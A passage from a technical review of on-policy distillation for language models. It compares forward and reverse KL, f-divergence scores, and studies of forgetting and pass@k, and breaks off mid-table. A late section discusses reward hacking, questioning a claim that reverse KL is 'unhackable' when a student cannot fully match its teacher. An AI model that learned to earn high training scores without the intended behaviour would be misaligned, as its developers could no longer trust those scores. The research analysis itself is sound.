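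Reverse KL doesn't always lower entropy, though. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small model with one layer of shared weights to imitate teachers over a 64-token vocabulary. The student's entropy was below the teacher's at first, but rose above it once there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher's probabilities were too spread out. Changing the two teachers to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) shows how this can happen. Every token now has a probability of only 0.01 at one or both prefixes. The best student under reverse KL is (0.476, 0.048, 0.476), with an entropy of 0.85 compared with the teacher's 0.11, and it writes the middle token nearly five times as often as the teacher does at either prefix.

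When the student is close to the teacher, the choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters, because their gradients agree to first order, a standard result that Zucchet and Linderman recall. For a student at (0.21, 0.30, 0.49) and the original teacher, forward KL gives (0.0100, 0, −0.0100) and reverse KL gives (0.0102, −0.0001, −0.0101). These updates are so similar that it would be odd to call one imitation and the other reinforcement learning.

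### Forward KL as a policy gradient

The usual formula for the forward-KL gradient averages over the teacher's tokens. Multiplying and dividing by the student's probability turns it into an average over the student's:

$$-\nabla D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v q(v)\,\nabla \log \pi(v) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\right]$$

This is a policy gradient whose score is the teacher's probability divided by the student's. In the original example, the scores for A, B and C are 1/3, 1 and 5. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1 from each score, which doesn't change the average update. The scores become −0.67, 0 and 4, while the log-ratios for reverse KL are −1.10, 0 and 1.61.

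The same rewriting works for any differentiable loss L on the student's next-token probabilities. By the chain rule,

$$-\nabla L = -\sum_v \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(v)}\,\nabla \pi(v) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(a)}\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\right]$$

The only condition is that the student gives every token some probability, as a softmax does. For half the sum of squared differences between the two models' probabilities, the score is q(a) − π(a), which gives −0.4, 0 and 0.4. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also has such a score. If the next token in the training text is C, the score is 1/π(C) = 10 for drawing C and 0 for any other token, so the update looks like reinforcement learning with a reward for guessing the right token.

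Zhao, Xin and colleagues base their column labels on a proposition in which the forward-KL gradient has the form of supervised fine-tuning and the reverse-KL gradient has the form of a policy gradient. Both formulas are correct. They look different because the first averages over the teacher's tokens and the second over the student's, but either gradient can be written in either form. If the form of its update were enough to make reverse-KL distillation reinforcement learning, then forward-KL distillation and supervised fine-tuning would be reinforcement learning too.

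A better reason to treat reverse KL as special is that its objective splits into a fixed reward and an entropy bonus. The log-ratio is a difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, so the teacher's term acts as the reward and the student's term gives the entropy bonus. The forward-KL score doesn't split this way because it is a ratio of the probabilities themselves.

For example, suppose the student's probability of C rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The log-ratio falls by 1.61 whatever the teacher's probability is, so an entropy term can account for the whole change. The forward-KL score falls by 4 if the teacher's probability is 0.5 and by 2 if it is 0.25, so no term that depends only on the student can account for the change.

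### Negative scores and sampled tokens

The two divergences also weight disagreements differently. In Wang and colleagues' version, the forward-KL score never falls below −1 but grows linearly with the ratio of teacher to student probability. The reverse-KL score grows only logarithmically with that ratio and has no lower limit. Wang and colleagues observe that the two scores always have the same sign, although the logits can still move differently, as B's logit does.

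They use this difference in a method where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a reference solution. The student trains with forward KL on its correct rollouts, so that a few disagreements with the teacher don't heavily penalize a successful answer. On incorrect rollouts, it trains with reverse KL on only the early part, because they found that the teacher became less able to correct a wrong answer as the student's text got longer. The method still uses an outcome reward, even though neither divergence contains one, because the correctness of the final answer determines which divergence to apply.

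The lack of a lower limit can produce very large reverse-KL updates. Suppose the student gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it a probability of one in a million. The gradient on that token's logit is 0.6 for forward KL and 3.4 for reverse KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* shows that each component of the forward-KL logit gradient lies between −1 and 1, whereas the reverse-KL gradient has no such limit. A small change in which prefixes appear can therefore greatly change the reverse-KL update.

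Sampling makes an even bigger difference. With one student token per prefix, the variance of the reverse-KL gradient in the original example is 0.32. The variance of the forward-KL gradient is 3.1 when estimated from the student's token, or 1.8 after subtracting 1 from each score. It is 0.62 when estimated from a token the teacher draws, as in fine-tuning. If the student's probability of C is 0.001, the student draws C once in a thousand visits, with a score of 500, and the variance of the estimate from the student's token rises to about 394. The policy-gradient form of forward KL is exact on average but can be nearly useless with single samples. Developers who want forward KL therefore usually use the teacher's probabilities for more tokens, so the student also learns about tokens it never drew.

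Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, argue that this matters most when the teacher and student write very differently. A sampled log-ratio penalizes the student's token without identifying a better one, so the student may have to find one by chance. When they distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family, using reverse KL, training was stable. When the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model from a different family, the student's scores dropped sharply, its gradients grew very large and its answers kept getting longer. Approximating reverse KL with 100 tokens per position failed in the same way, so noise from sampling a single token can't be the whole explanation.

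Their remedy trains the student to predict the teacher's most likely next token at each of the student's own prefixes, alongside an outcome reward. The weight on this prediction loss shrinks over time. With Qwen3-30B-A3B teaching Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reverse-KL distillation | 25.7 |
| Reverse KL with an outcome reward | 41.7 |
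| Outcome reward alone | 43.4 |
| Teacher's top token with an outcome reward | 45.6 |

Adding reverse KL to the outcome reward seems to have hurt performance slightly, and adding a loss for predicting the teacher's top token helped. But this comparison doesn't test the prediction loss alone, so it can't show how well forward KL works without an outcome reward.

Liu and colleagues describe their loss as forward KL with only the top token kept. That truncation removes forward KL's usual mode-covering behaviour. In the three-token example, the student that minimizes this loss would always write C, although the teacher writes C only half the time. Liu and colleagues found that including more of the teacher's tokens brought no consistent gain.

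### Whether gradients pass through the reward

Forward and reverse KL are both f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over tokens sampled from the student, where u is the teacher's probability of a token divided by the student's, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL uses f(u) = −log u, and forward KL uses f(u) = u log u.

A developer might try to switch divergences by changing one line of a reinforcement-learning script, so that the reward becomes −f(u) and the program treats it as a constant. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, show why this generally fails. The reward depends on the student's own probability, so the exact gradient contains a second term, and the correct score is

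$$-f(u) + u\,f'(u)$$

For reverse KL, the second term is the constant −1, which has no effect on average. This is why the Thinking Machines script works. For forward KL, the correct score is u. Omitting the second term gives −u log u instead, which makes the scores for A, B and C 0.37, 0 and −8.05. This heavily penalizes the student for drawing the teacher's most likely token, so the average update moves the student away from the teacher.

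They tested both versions with Qwen3 students on competition mathematics and a 68-problem tool-use benchmark. Each score below comes from a run's best checkpoint. *DRIFT* (2026) also turns the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between forward and reverse KL, into an advantage for each token.

| Divergence | Mathematics, uncorrected | Mathematics, corrected | Tool use, uncorrected | Tool use, corrected |
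|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Below starting score | 46.4 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Below starting score | 48.9 | 0 | 60.3 |
| Reverse KL | 49.0 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |

The students started at 38.4 in mathematics and 24.6 in tool use. For reverse KL, where theory predicts no difference on average, the tool-use gain amounts to one problem out of 68.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of other divergences entirely to the wrong score, which goes too far because a developer who differentiates the exact divergence never makes this mistake. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found that forward KL collapsed on student rollouts, and attributes this to the student having to cover the teacher's whole distribution at its own prefixes. But an uncorrected score could produce a similar collapse, so one has to know how a developer computed the loss before blaming the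 divergence.

The corrected scores also make the family easier to compare. The last column gives the strength of the upward push on C's logit when the student's probabilities are (0.699, 0.3, 0.001):

| Divergence | Score, up to a constant | A | B | C | Push on rare C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u | −1.10 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.007 |
| Forward KL | u − 1 | −0.67 | 0 | 4 | 0.499 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log((1 + u)/2) | −0.20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
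| Sum of absolute differences | +1 if u > 1, −1 if u < 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.002 |

Forward KL still pushes the student toward tokens to which it gives low probability, because the score grows in inverse proportion to the student's probability. Reverse KL is the only smooth f-divergence, apart from multiples of it, whose score splits into a term that depends only on the teacher and a term that depends only on the student, because only a logarithm turns a ratio into a difference. The other smooth f-divergences therefore can't be read as a fixed reward plus an entropy bonus.

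### Replacing KL with the sign of the disagreement

Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, go further and keep only the sign of the log-ratio. Their method, BinaryOPD, gives a sampled token a reward of +1 if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's and −1 if it is lower.

The BinaryOPD paper compares the method with reverse KL on five student-teacher pairs in mathematics and two in coding. BinaryOPD's average score was 0.2 to 1 point higher in four of the mathematics pairs and slightly lower, by at most 1 point, in the fifth and in both coding pairs. The paper attributes this result to the student repeatedly returning to similar prefixes during on-policy training. When the student's probability for a token overshoots the teacher's, the reward changes sign and pushes it back.

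BinaryOPD uses rewards of +1 and −1, which are the scores in the last row of the table above. On average, it therefore minimizes the sum of absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. This sum is twice the total variation distance and is also an f-divergence. BinaryOPD therefore still trains the student to match a distribution, even though it doesn't use KL and its reward looks more like textbook reinforcement learning than a log-ratio does.

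In another experiment, Lin, Long and colleagues asked which tokens matter, using a 4-billion-parameter student whose average mathematics score was 42.0 before training. They sorted tokens by log-ratio, with cutoffs at 0.8 and −0.8, and gave the same reward of +1 to different groups:

| Tokens with a reward of +1 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only those the teacher strongly prefers (under 1.5% of tokens) | 64.5 |
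| Those and all tokens with mild disagreement | 64.3 |
| Every token | 40.3 |
| Reverse KL, for comparison | 64.1 |

They conclude that training can push most tokens away from the teacher without much harm, provided the few strong disagreements go the right way. There may be a simpler explanation. In the policy gradient, adding a constant to every score has no average effect, so giving +1 to every token amounts to giving no reward. For the same reason, giving +1 to all tokens except those the student strongly overuses is equivalent to giving −1 to the overused tokens and 0 to the rest. Training therefore doesn't push the tokens with mild disagreement in the wrong direction on average. The experiment does suggest that either kind of strong disagreement provides enough signal by itself. It also shows that the method doesn't need negative scores, since the student did well without any.

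### Positions where the teacher is uncertain

Mode-seeking should do the most damage where the teacher has several good options. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reverse KL (*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*). On competition problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens came from positions where its entropy was at least 1, compared with 6.8% for the student.

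Jin and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with 80 tokens, five of which the teacher favours. The student drew only from its own ten most likely tokens, and a log-ratio reward adjusted the logit of the token it drew. The student's top token changed 7 times during training with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one. They attribute this to unstable reverse-KL rewards, but the design probably accounts for some of it. An uncertain teacher gives much of its probability to tokens outside any list of ten, so the student's average reward stays negative even when it has the right proportions within its list. An equally negative reward for every token would cancel out in an ordinary policy gradient, but here it lowers the logit of whichever token the student draws, until another token replaces it on the list.

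Their method keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which is about 15–20% of positions. They compute the forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. The table shows the gains over plain reverse-KL distillation, in points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks with eight attempts per problem:

| Student size | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in pass@8 |
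|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 billion | 1.80 | 5.05 |

Pass@8 rose more than average accuracy in all three students, as we would expect if they kept more ways of solving a problem. But some of the benchmarks are small. On AIME'24, the 4-billion-parameter student's pass@8 rose from 26.7% to 36.7%, a difference of only three problems.

The evidence for choosing positions by entropy is weaker. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 68.7% accuracy with the selective version, 67.6% with forward KL added at every position, and 67.8% with reverse KL alone. On AIME'25, adding forward KL at every position beat the selective version on pass@8 by one problem. Adding it at a random 20% of positions did worse than the selective version on all four benchmarks in that test.

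Jin and colleagues also tried the standard remedy from reinforcement learning, a larger entropy bonus. It kept the student's entropy about as high as their method did, but the student matched the teacher less closely at uncertain positions, and its average accuracy on MATH500 was 66.9%. One likely reason is that the best student matches the teacher only when the bonus has a weight of 1. A weight of 1.25 moves the target in the three-token example from the teacher's (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.22, 0.31, 0.47), which raises the probability of A, the teacher's least likely token. Adding forward KL over the full vocabulary would keep the target at the teacher's probabilities.

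## Controlled experiments on who writes the text and which KL is used

Moving from supervised fine-tuning to reverse-KL distillation on the student's own text changes both the source of the text and the divergence. Much of the interest in the source comes from work on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks while learning a new one. In 2025, two groups reported that reinforcement learning causes far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and both attributed the difference to on-policy data. If they are right about the cause, on-policy distillation should also cause less forgetting, even without an outcome reward.

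### Two studies that credit on-policy data

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-task and old-task scores each method reached. Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task and left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning also improved new-task scores but lowered scores on the older benchmarks, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

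Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the original model. They illustrate this with a small network that labels handwritten digits, where any label of the right parity counts as correct. Suppose that for an image of a 4 the network starts with a probability of 0.16 on each even label and 0.04 on each odd one. Reinforcement learning can raise the even labels to 0.2 each, for a KL of 0.22 nats between the new network and the old one. Fine-tuning on data that labels every even digit "0" moves the network toward a KL of 1.83 nats.

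In experiments with this kind of network, the KL between the original and trained versions, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 across both methods. For language models, the R² was 0.71. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues then ran four methods on the chemistry questions to find out which feature of reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. Two methods trained on the student's own answers: GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and a method that reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones. The other two trained on text from other models, one with only correct answers and one with wrong answers as well. The two on-policy methods forgot about equally little, and the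 two offline methods forgot more, so learning from wrong answers didn't seem to explain the difference.

This comparison still varies more than when the data was generated. GPT-4o wrote the correct chemistry answers for the offline methods, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for mathematics, so the offline students learned from another model's style as well as from a fixed dataset. The learning rate is a less likely explanation, because the researchers tried five values for each method, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for fine-tuning and from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning.

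Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) partly separate style from timing in *Retaining by Doing*, which first appeared in 2025. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a specified number (for example, 3 × 7 + 10 = 31). Llama-3.3-70B wrote the fine-tuning text. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average drop on the other tasks, in points, for the two larger models. A negative drop is an improvement.

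| Model | Target task | Fine-tuning gain | Fine-tuning drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

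In a further condition, the student's starting checkpoint wrote the fine-tuning text, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. The student still forgot a great deal, even though the text was in its own style. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after training on text from the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.3 after GRPO. When Qwen students instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones, they matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on the target task with little or no forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty rarely made a difference, and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, also caused little forgetting in most cases.

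In both studies, however, every on-policy method also checks answers, either to compute a reward or to discard wrong ones, so neither study tests teacher scoring of the student's text without answer checking.

Chen and colleagues connect their results to KL direction with a simulation, in which a bell curve for old knowledge and another for a new task stand in for a language model. Forward KL learned from samples of the new task, and reverse KL from the model's own samples. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old curve, while reverse KL left that curve largely intact. But the forward-KL run used a learning rate of 0.15 and the reverse-KL run one of 0.01, and at 0.01 forward KL failed to learn the new task. The simulation therefore changed the source of the samples, the KL direction and the learning rate together. (With only one curve in the model, forward KL forgot slightly less,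 0.64 compared with 0.70.)

### Varying the three factors separately

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, by three researchers at the University of Cambridge, separates the effects of those three factors. The student was Llama-3.2-1B. For each of three tasks (medical questions, science questions and Countdown with three numbers), the researchers trained a separate teacher from Llama-3.1-8B. On each task, they tested every combination of student-written or teacher-written text, forward or reverse KL, and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted 150 steps and used the exact KL over the full vocabulary.

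No run checked answers during distillation. But the medical and science teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and formatting, so only the Countdown runs also had no reward-trained teachers.

The source of the text made almost no difference to the best average accuracy, which was 72% for student-written text and 73% for teacher-written text. The choice of KL mattered more. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The medical task shows how badly reverse KL can fail:

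| | Student-written, low rate | Student-written, high rate | Teacher-written, low rate | Teacher-written, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 67.0 | 55.7 | 68.2 | 62.8 |
| Reverse KL | 69.3 | 59.3 | 5.7 | 46.0 |

A score of 5.7% is far below what guessing would earn on multiple-choice questions, so that student presumably often failed to give a usable answer. The result also varied a lot between seeds. The teacher had written its text at a temperature of 0.5, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 with the same loss increased the score to 27.0%. With forward KL, the same change moved the score by only 0.2 points. This difference fits the theory that reverse-KL updates can change sharply with the prefixes.

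Forgetting was measured by the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks. At the low learning rate this average changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the high rate it fell by 11.2 to 14.0, regardless of who wrote the text. In a finer sweep on Countdown, students trained on teacher-written text forgot slightly less in nearly every matched comparison. Learning the new task didn't require forgetting, since forward KL did equally well on it at the low rate. At the high rate, scores fell strongly on tests of knowledge, coding, instruction following and emotional understanding, but usually rose a little on those of truthfulness and social bias.

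The study also tests a claim by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights. At the low rate, 85.3% to 89.6% of the student's weights changed by less than one millionth, compared with 51.9% to 60.0% at the high rate. In every matched comparison, training on teacher-written text left at least as many weights below that threshold as training on student-written text.

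This kind of sparsity may be weak evidence about learning. Shenfeld and colleagues traced it in their runs to bfloat16, a compact number format that rounds coarsely. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a step of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value, while a step of 0.00005 moves the weight to the next one. When they trained in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. The Cambridge runs used an Adam-family optimizer, whose early steps tend to be about as large as the learning rate, so rounding could also explain the pattern there.

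The main results held up in several variations. The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5 models, and on Countdown they estimated the KL from a single sampled token instead of computing it exactly. They also turned off gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Clipping had been active at every recorded step on Countdown. Without it, reverse KL did much worse and forward KL still worked, but neither source of text gained a consistent advantage.

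### A gradual move from the teacher's text to the student's

Comparing only two sources could miss an effect in between or beyond them. The researchers therefore built a text generator with a dial, written here as m:

$$\pi_m(v) \propto \pi(v)^{(1+m)/2}\; q(v)^{(1-m)/2}$$

At m = −1 the teacher writes the text, and at m = 1 the student does. At m = 0 the generator is an even blend of the two. If the student gives three tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the teacher gives them (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the blend is (0.40, 0.34, 0.26). Above 1 the generator exaggerates the student's preferences, and below −1 it exaggerates the teacher's. Without limits, this could favour tokens with low probability under both models, so the researchers limit the exaggeration and apply it only to reasonably probable tokens. With those limits, m = 2 gives (0.72, 0.21, 0.07).

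On Countdown, forward KL kept accuracy above 80% across the full range from student-leaning to teacher-leaning text, and at the low learning rate accuracy varied by only 5.2 points. Reverse KL at the low rate did well with student-leaning text and poorly with teacher-leaning text. At the high rate it was unstable across the whole range and occasionally collapsed. For Llama, forgetting and sparsity changed little across the range. In a single-seed repeat with Qwen at the high rate, student-leaning text generally made forgetting worse.

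Runs with similar final scores can train very differently. When trained with forward KL on its own text, the Llama student produced mostly incoherent output for a while on the science and medical tasks. After 10 to 20 steps, both the student and the teacher spread their probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary at later positions, so the KL between them was small there and the student had little to learn from those tokens. The earliest tokens recovered first, and the teacher could then correct the next ones from sensible prefixes.

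By step 50 the student averaged 37% on science and 56% on medicine, with its old abilities nearly intact. The tests used a temperature of 0.5, but the student wrote its training text at 1. When the researchers resampled one science checkpoint on 20 prompts, accuracy stayed high up to a temperature of 0.7 and dropped sharply at 1. Judging the student only by its training text would therefore have underrated it, and the KL alone would not have revealed the problem at temperature 1.

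### Repeated attempts, harder problems and later reinforcement learning

On student-written text at the low rate, forward and reverse KL gave similar accuracy on a single attempt at Countdown, but students trained with forward KL solved clearly more problems when given ten attempts (pass@10). Qwen students showed the same difference. Jin and colleagues also found that adding forward KL improved pass@8.

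The source of the text mattered more when the researchers tested the same students, without further training, on a harder version of the task with four numbers. Under both KL directions, students trained on text that leaned toward their own scored 10 to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's text. This is the clearest benefit of on-policy text in the study. It probably arises because students make more mistakes on harder problems, and a student trained on its own text has practiced continuing from them, as we would expect from DAgger.

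The advantage didn't reliably last through further training. The researchers trained 24 distilled checkpoints for 300 steps with reinforcement learning on four-number Countdown, with a reward for correct solutions. Reverse-KL checkpoints from the low learning rate improved quickly, but then their rewards collapsed. The highest final rewards came from students distilled on *teacher-written* text, with forward KL at the low rate or reverse KL at the high rate, although these had started near 0%. The ranking is tentative because the rewards come from training problems rather than a held-out test, and all the runs used the same reinforcement-learning seed.

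A separate experiment used mathematics problems whose solutions averaged 622 tokens, compared with 94 to 135 in the main tasks. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 53.1% on MATH-500 before training. After training, the best checkpoint in each condition scored between 53.3% and 59.0%, with reverse KL on student-written text at the low rate scoring highest. Because each condition was run only once and the best checkpoint was chosen using MATH-500 itself, this is only weak evidence that on-policy text helps more as answers get longer.

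### A teacher that reasons in Spanish

A small experiment in the same study tested whether a student picks up habits unrelated to the task. The teacher, Qwen2.5-3B, received a worked solution to each science question and an instruction to use only Spanish. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, received no such instruction, and GPT-5 judged the language of its answers after training. The student switched almost entirely to Spanish in nearly every condition. It kept writing mostly in English only when trained with reverse KL on its own text.

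The researchers suggest that, despite its instructions, the teacher still gives English words a high probability when the preceding text is in English. Reverse KL barely raises the probability of Spanish words that the student almost never writes, so the student can keep writing English words that are likely under both models. When the teacher writes the text, the student trains on Spanish prefixes, after which English words no longer match the teacher's predictions so easily. Even reverse KL transferred the language in this setting.

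With the same teacher and prompts, the choice of loss and text source determined whether the student picked up a very visible habit. This doesn't show that on-policy reverse KL filters out unwanted habits in general. The researchers ran each condition only once, and the student already had a fluent alternative to which the teacher gave reasonable probability. If the teacher gave very low probability to every alternative to a habit, the student could not reach a low reverse KL by avoiding that habit.

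### How far the studies conflict

The Cambridge results contradict the idea that on-policy text reduces forgetting regardless of the training signal. They don't overturn the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, because the main comparison has no condition with an outcome reward.

The learning rate doesn't account for that finding either. Chen and colleagues list a single learning rate for each model, apparently for all methods. Llama-3.2-1B trained at 1 × 10⁻⁴, twice the Cambridge study's high rate, and dropped at most 1.6 points under GRPO, compared with 24.2 to 28.9 under fine-tuning on the larger model's text. Llama-3.1-8B trained at 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the Cambridge study's low rate, and still dropped at least 27.8 points under fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting when students trained on answers from their starting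 checkpoint, but those students learned less of the target task, even with more epochs.

Some of the contrast may come from the use of different tests. After fine-tuning on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. A drop to zero may mean that the model still had the knowledge to answer but had started to treat every request as an arithmetic puzzle. The Cambridge average includes multiple-choice tests, which could be less sensitive to such a change.

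On-policy text may reduce forgetting only when more than one solution can satisfy the training signal. Many solutions can earn a reward for correct answers, and a student that learns from its own samples will tend to settle on one close to what it already does. In distillation, the teacher supplies a single target at each prefix, so a student that learns to match it ends up about equally far from its starting point, whoever wrote the text. This is an inference from the three studies, none of which tested it directly.

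Some other results also fit the distance explanation. Both 2025 groups fine-tuned models on text generated by models trained with reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off as with reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues found only slightly more forgetting. Text already generated by another model can therefore preserve old abilities if it trains the model toward a nearby solution. But distance doesn't explain all forgetting. Across their models, tasks and methods, Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and the KL from the starting model. For example, after MMLU training, Llama-3.2-1B had a smaller KL when trained on its own old answers than when trained on the larger model's (39.3 compared with 48.4), but it had forgotten more.

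If the inference is right, a student trained with reinforcement learning could forget less than a distilled student even when both write their own text, and the outcome reward would then be part of the cause. The Cambridge evidence for distillation comes from students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and answers of at most about 2,000 tokens. Larger models write much longer reasoning texts, where small differences between student and teacher can compound further. The researchers measured accuracy, forgetting, weight changes and language, but not goal-directed behaviour. The Spanish test comes closest to testing conduct, but almost every word shows which language a model is using, while its pursuit of a goal may depend on a few decisions in a long text.

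## Observed training runs: easier sampling, repetition and reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model learns to earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Thinking Machines' 2025 post argues that reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low KL always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable and likely from the teacher's point of view. A separate reward model can give a high score to text that nobody wants, but a student can bring the KL to zero only by writing what the teacher would write.

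That argument works when the KL between whole texts is close to zero, but a smaller student may never reach a KL that low. A gap of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 150 nats over a 3,000-token answer. The student can then match the teacher only imperfectly, and the match with the lowest KL isn't necessarily the most useful. Training also usually measures the KL one token at a time, at prefixes that the teacher might never write. In the post's ice-cube example, the teacher hardly penalized the wrong final answer.

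### Gains that fade with more attempts

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, by Han Cui and colleagues, describes two training runs that worked and one that collapsed. In the successful runs, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The teachers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, were versions of the same model that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning. Each run had 100 rounds of 256 student answers to hard math problems, with the sampled log-ratio as the score and a very small KL penalty toward the starting student. With the JustRL teacher, the student's accuracy on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

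Cui and colleagues then drew 256 answers per problem from the student before and after training. The trained student had a large lead on single attempts, but the lead shrank with more attempts and disappeared at the largest number. With each of the two teachers, five problems still seemed solvable only after training. For those problems, they drew another 768 answers from the starting student and checked solutions by hand. In seven of the ten cases, the extra answers included a correct one. In two more, the automatic checker had missed a valid solution by the starting student, and in the last, the trained student had reached the right number by invalid reasoning.

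The starting student had therefore solved every problem that either trained student solved. It had solved 73 of the 90 problems, compared with 65 for the student trained with JustRL and 63 for the one trained with DeepScaleR. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that these totals exaggerate the loss, because they searched for missed solutions only among the starting student's answers.

A problem can also count as "solvable" even if the student rarely solves it. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If training raises its success rate to one in three, the set of solvable problems stays the same, but users would notice the improvement. With the JustRL teacher, success rates rose on 90.6% of the problems the starting student could already solve.

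The teachers may have had few new solutions to pass on, since both came from the student's starting checkpoint. The DeepScaleR run also appears to have scored text with the teacher at a temperature of 0.75, which sharpens the target. For example, teacher probabilities of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would become (0.16, 0.28, 0.56), and a student that matches the sharper distribution will sample unusual approaches less often.

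*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with larger teachers, which makes the first of these explanations less likely to be sufficient on its own. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The teachers had 4 to 32 billion parameters, including a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. Distilled students did better than the original student with up to about 64 attempts per problem, but by 1,024 attempts the original had roughly caught up. On tests with short numerical answers, some of those late successes may be lucky guesses of the kind that Cui and colleagues removed by hand.

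Distillation can look much more effective when students get fewer attempts per problem. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, also distilled JustRL-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Average pass@8 over nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 61.8%, compared with 55.6% for GRPO. On AIME'24, the number of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 11 to 23 out of 30. These gains are consistent with the fading curves, because eight attempts are too few to show which problems a student can solve only rarely. The one-problem rise in pass@64 in the Qwen3 report is also weak evidence that distillation adds abilities.

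Cui's and Wang's groups both take the fading gains as support for viewing distillation as reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning often shows the same pattern. But a student that only copied a reward-trained teacher could inherit the pattern from it. Sampling could also contribute, since a student that learns only from tokens it samples has little chance of learning a solution it never writes, however those tokens are scored.

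### A student that stopped finishing its answers

In the run that collapsed, the student was again Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off. Cui and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens and tested on the same AIME problems.

| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reached the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
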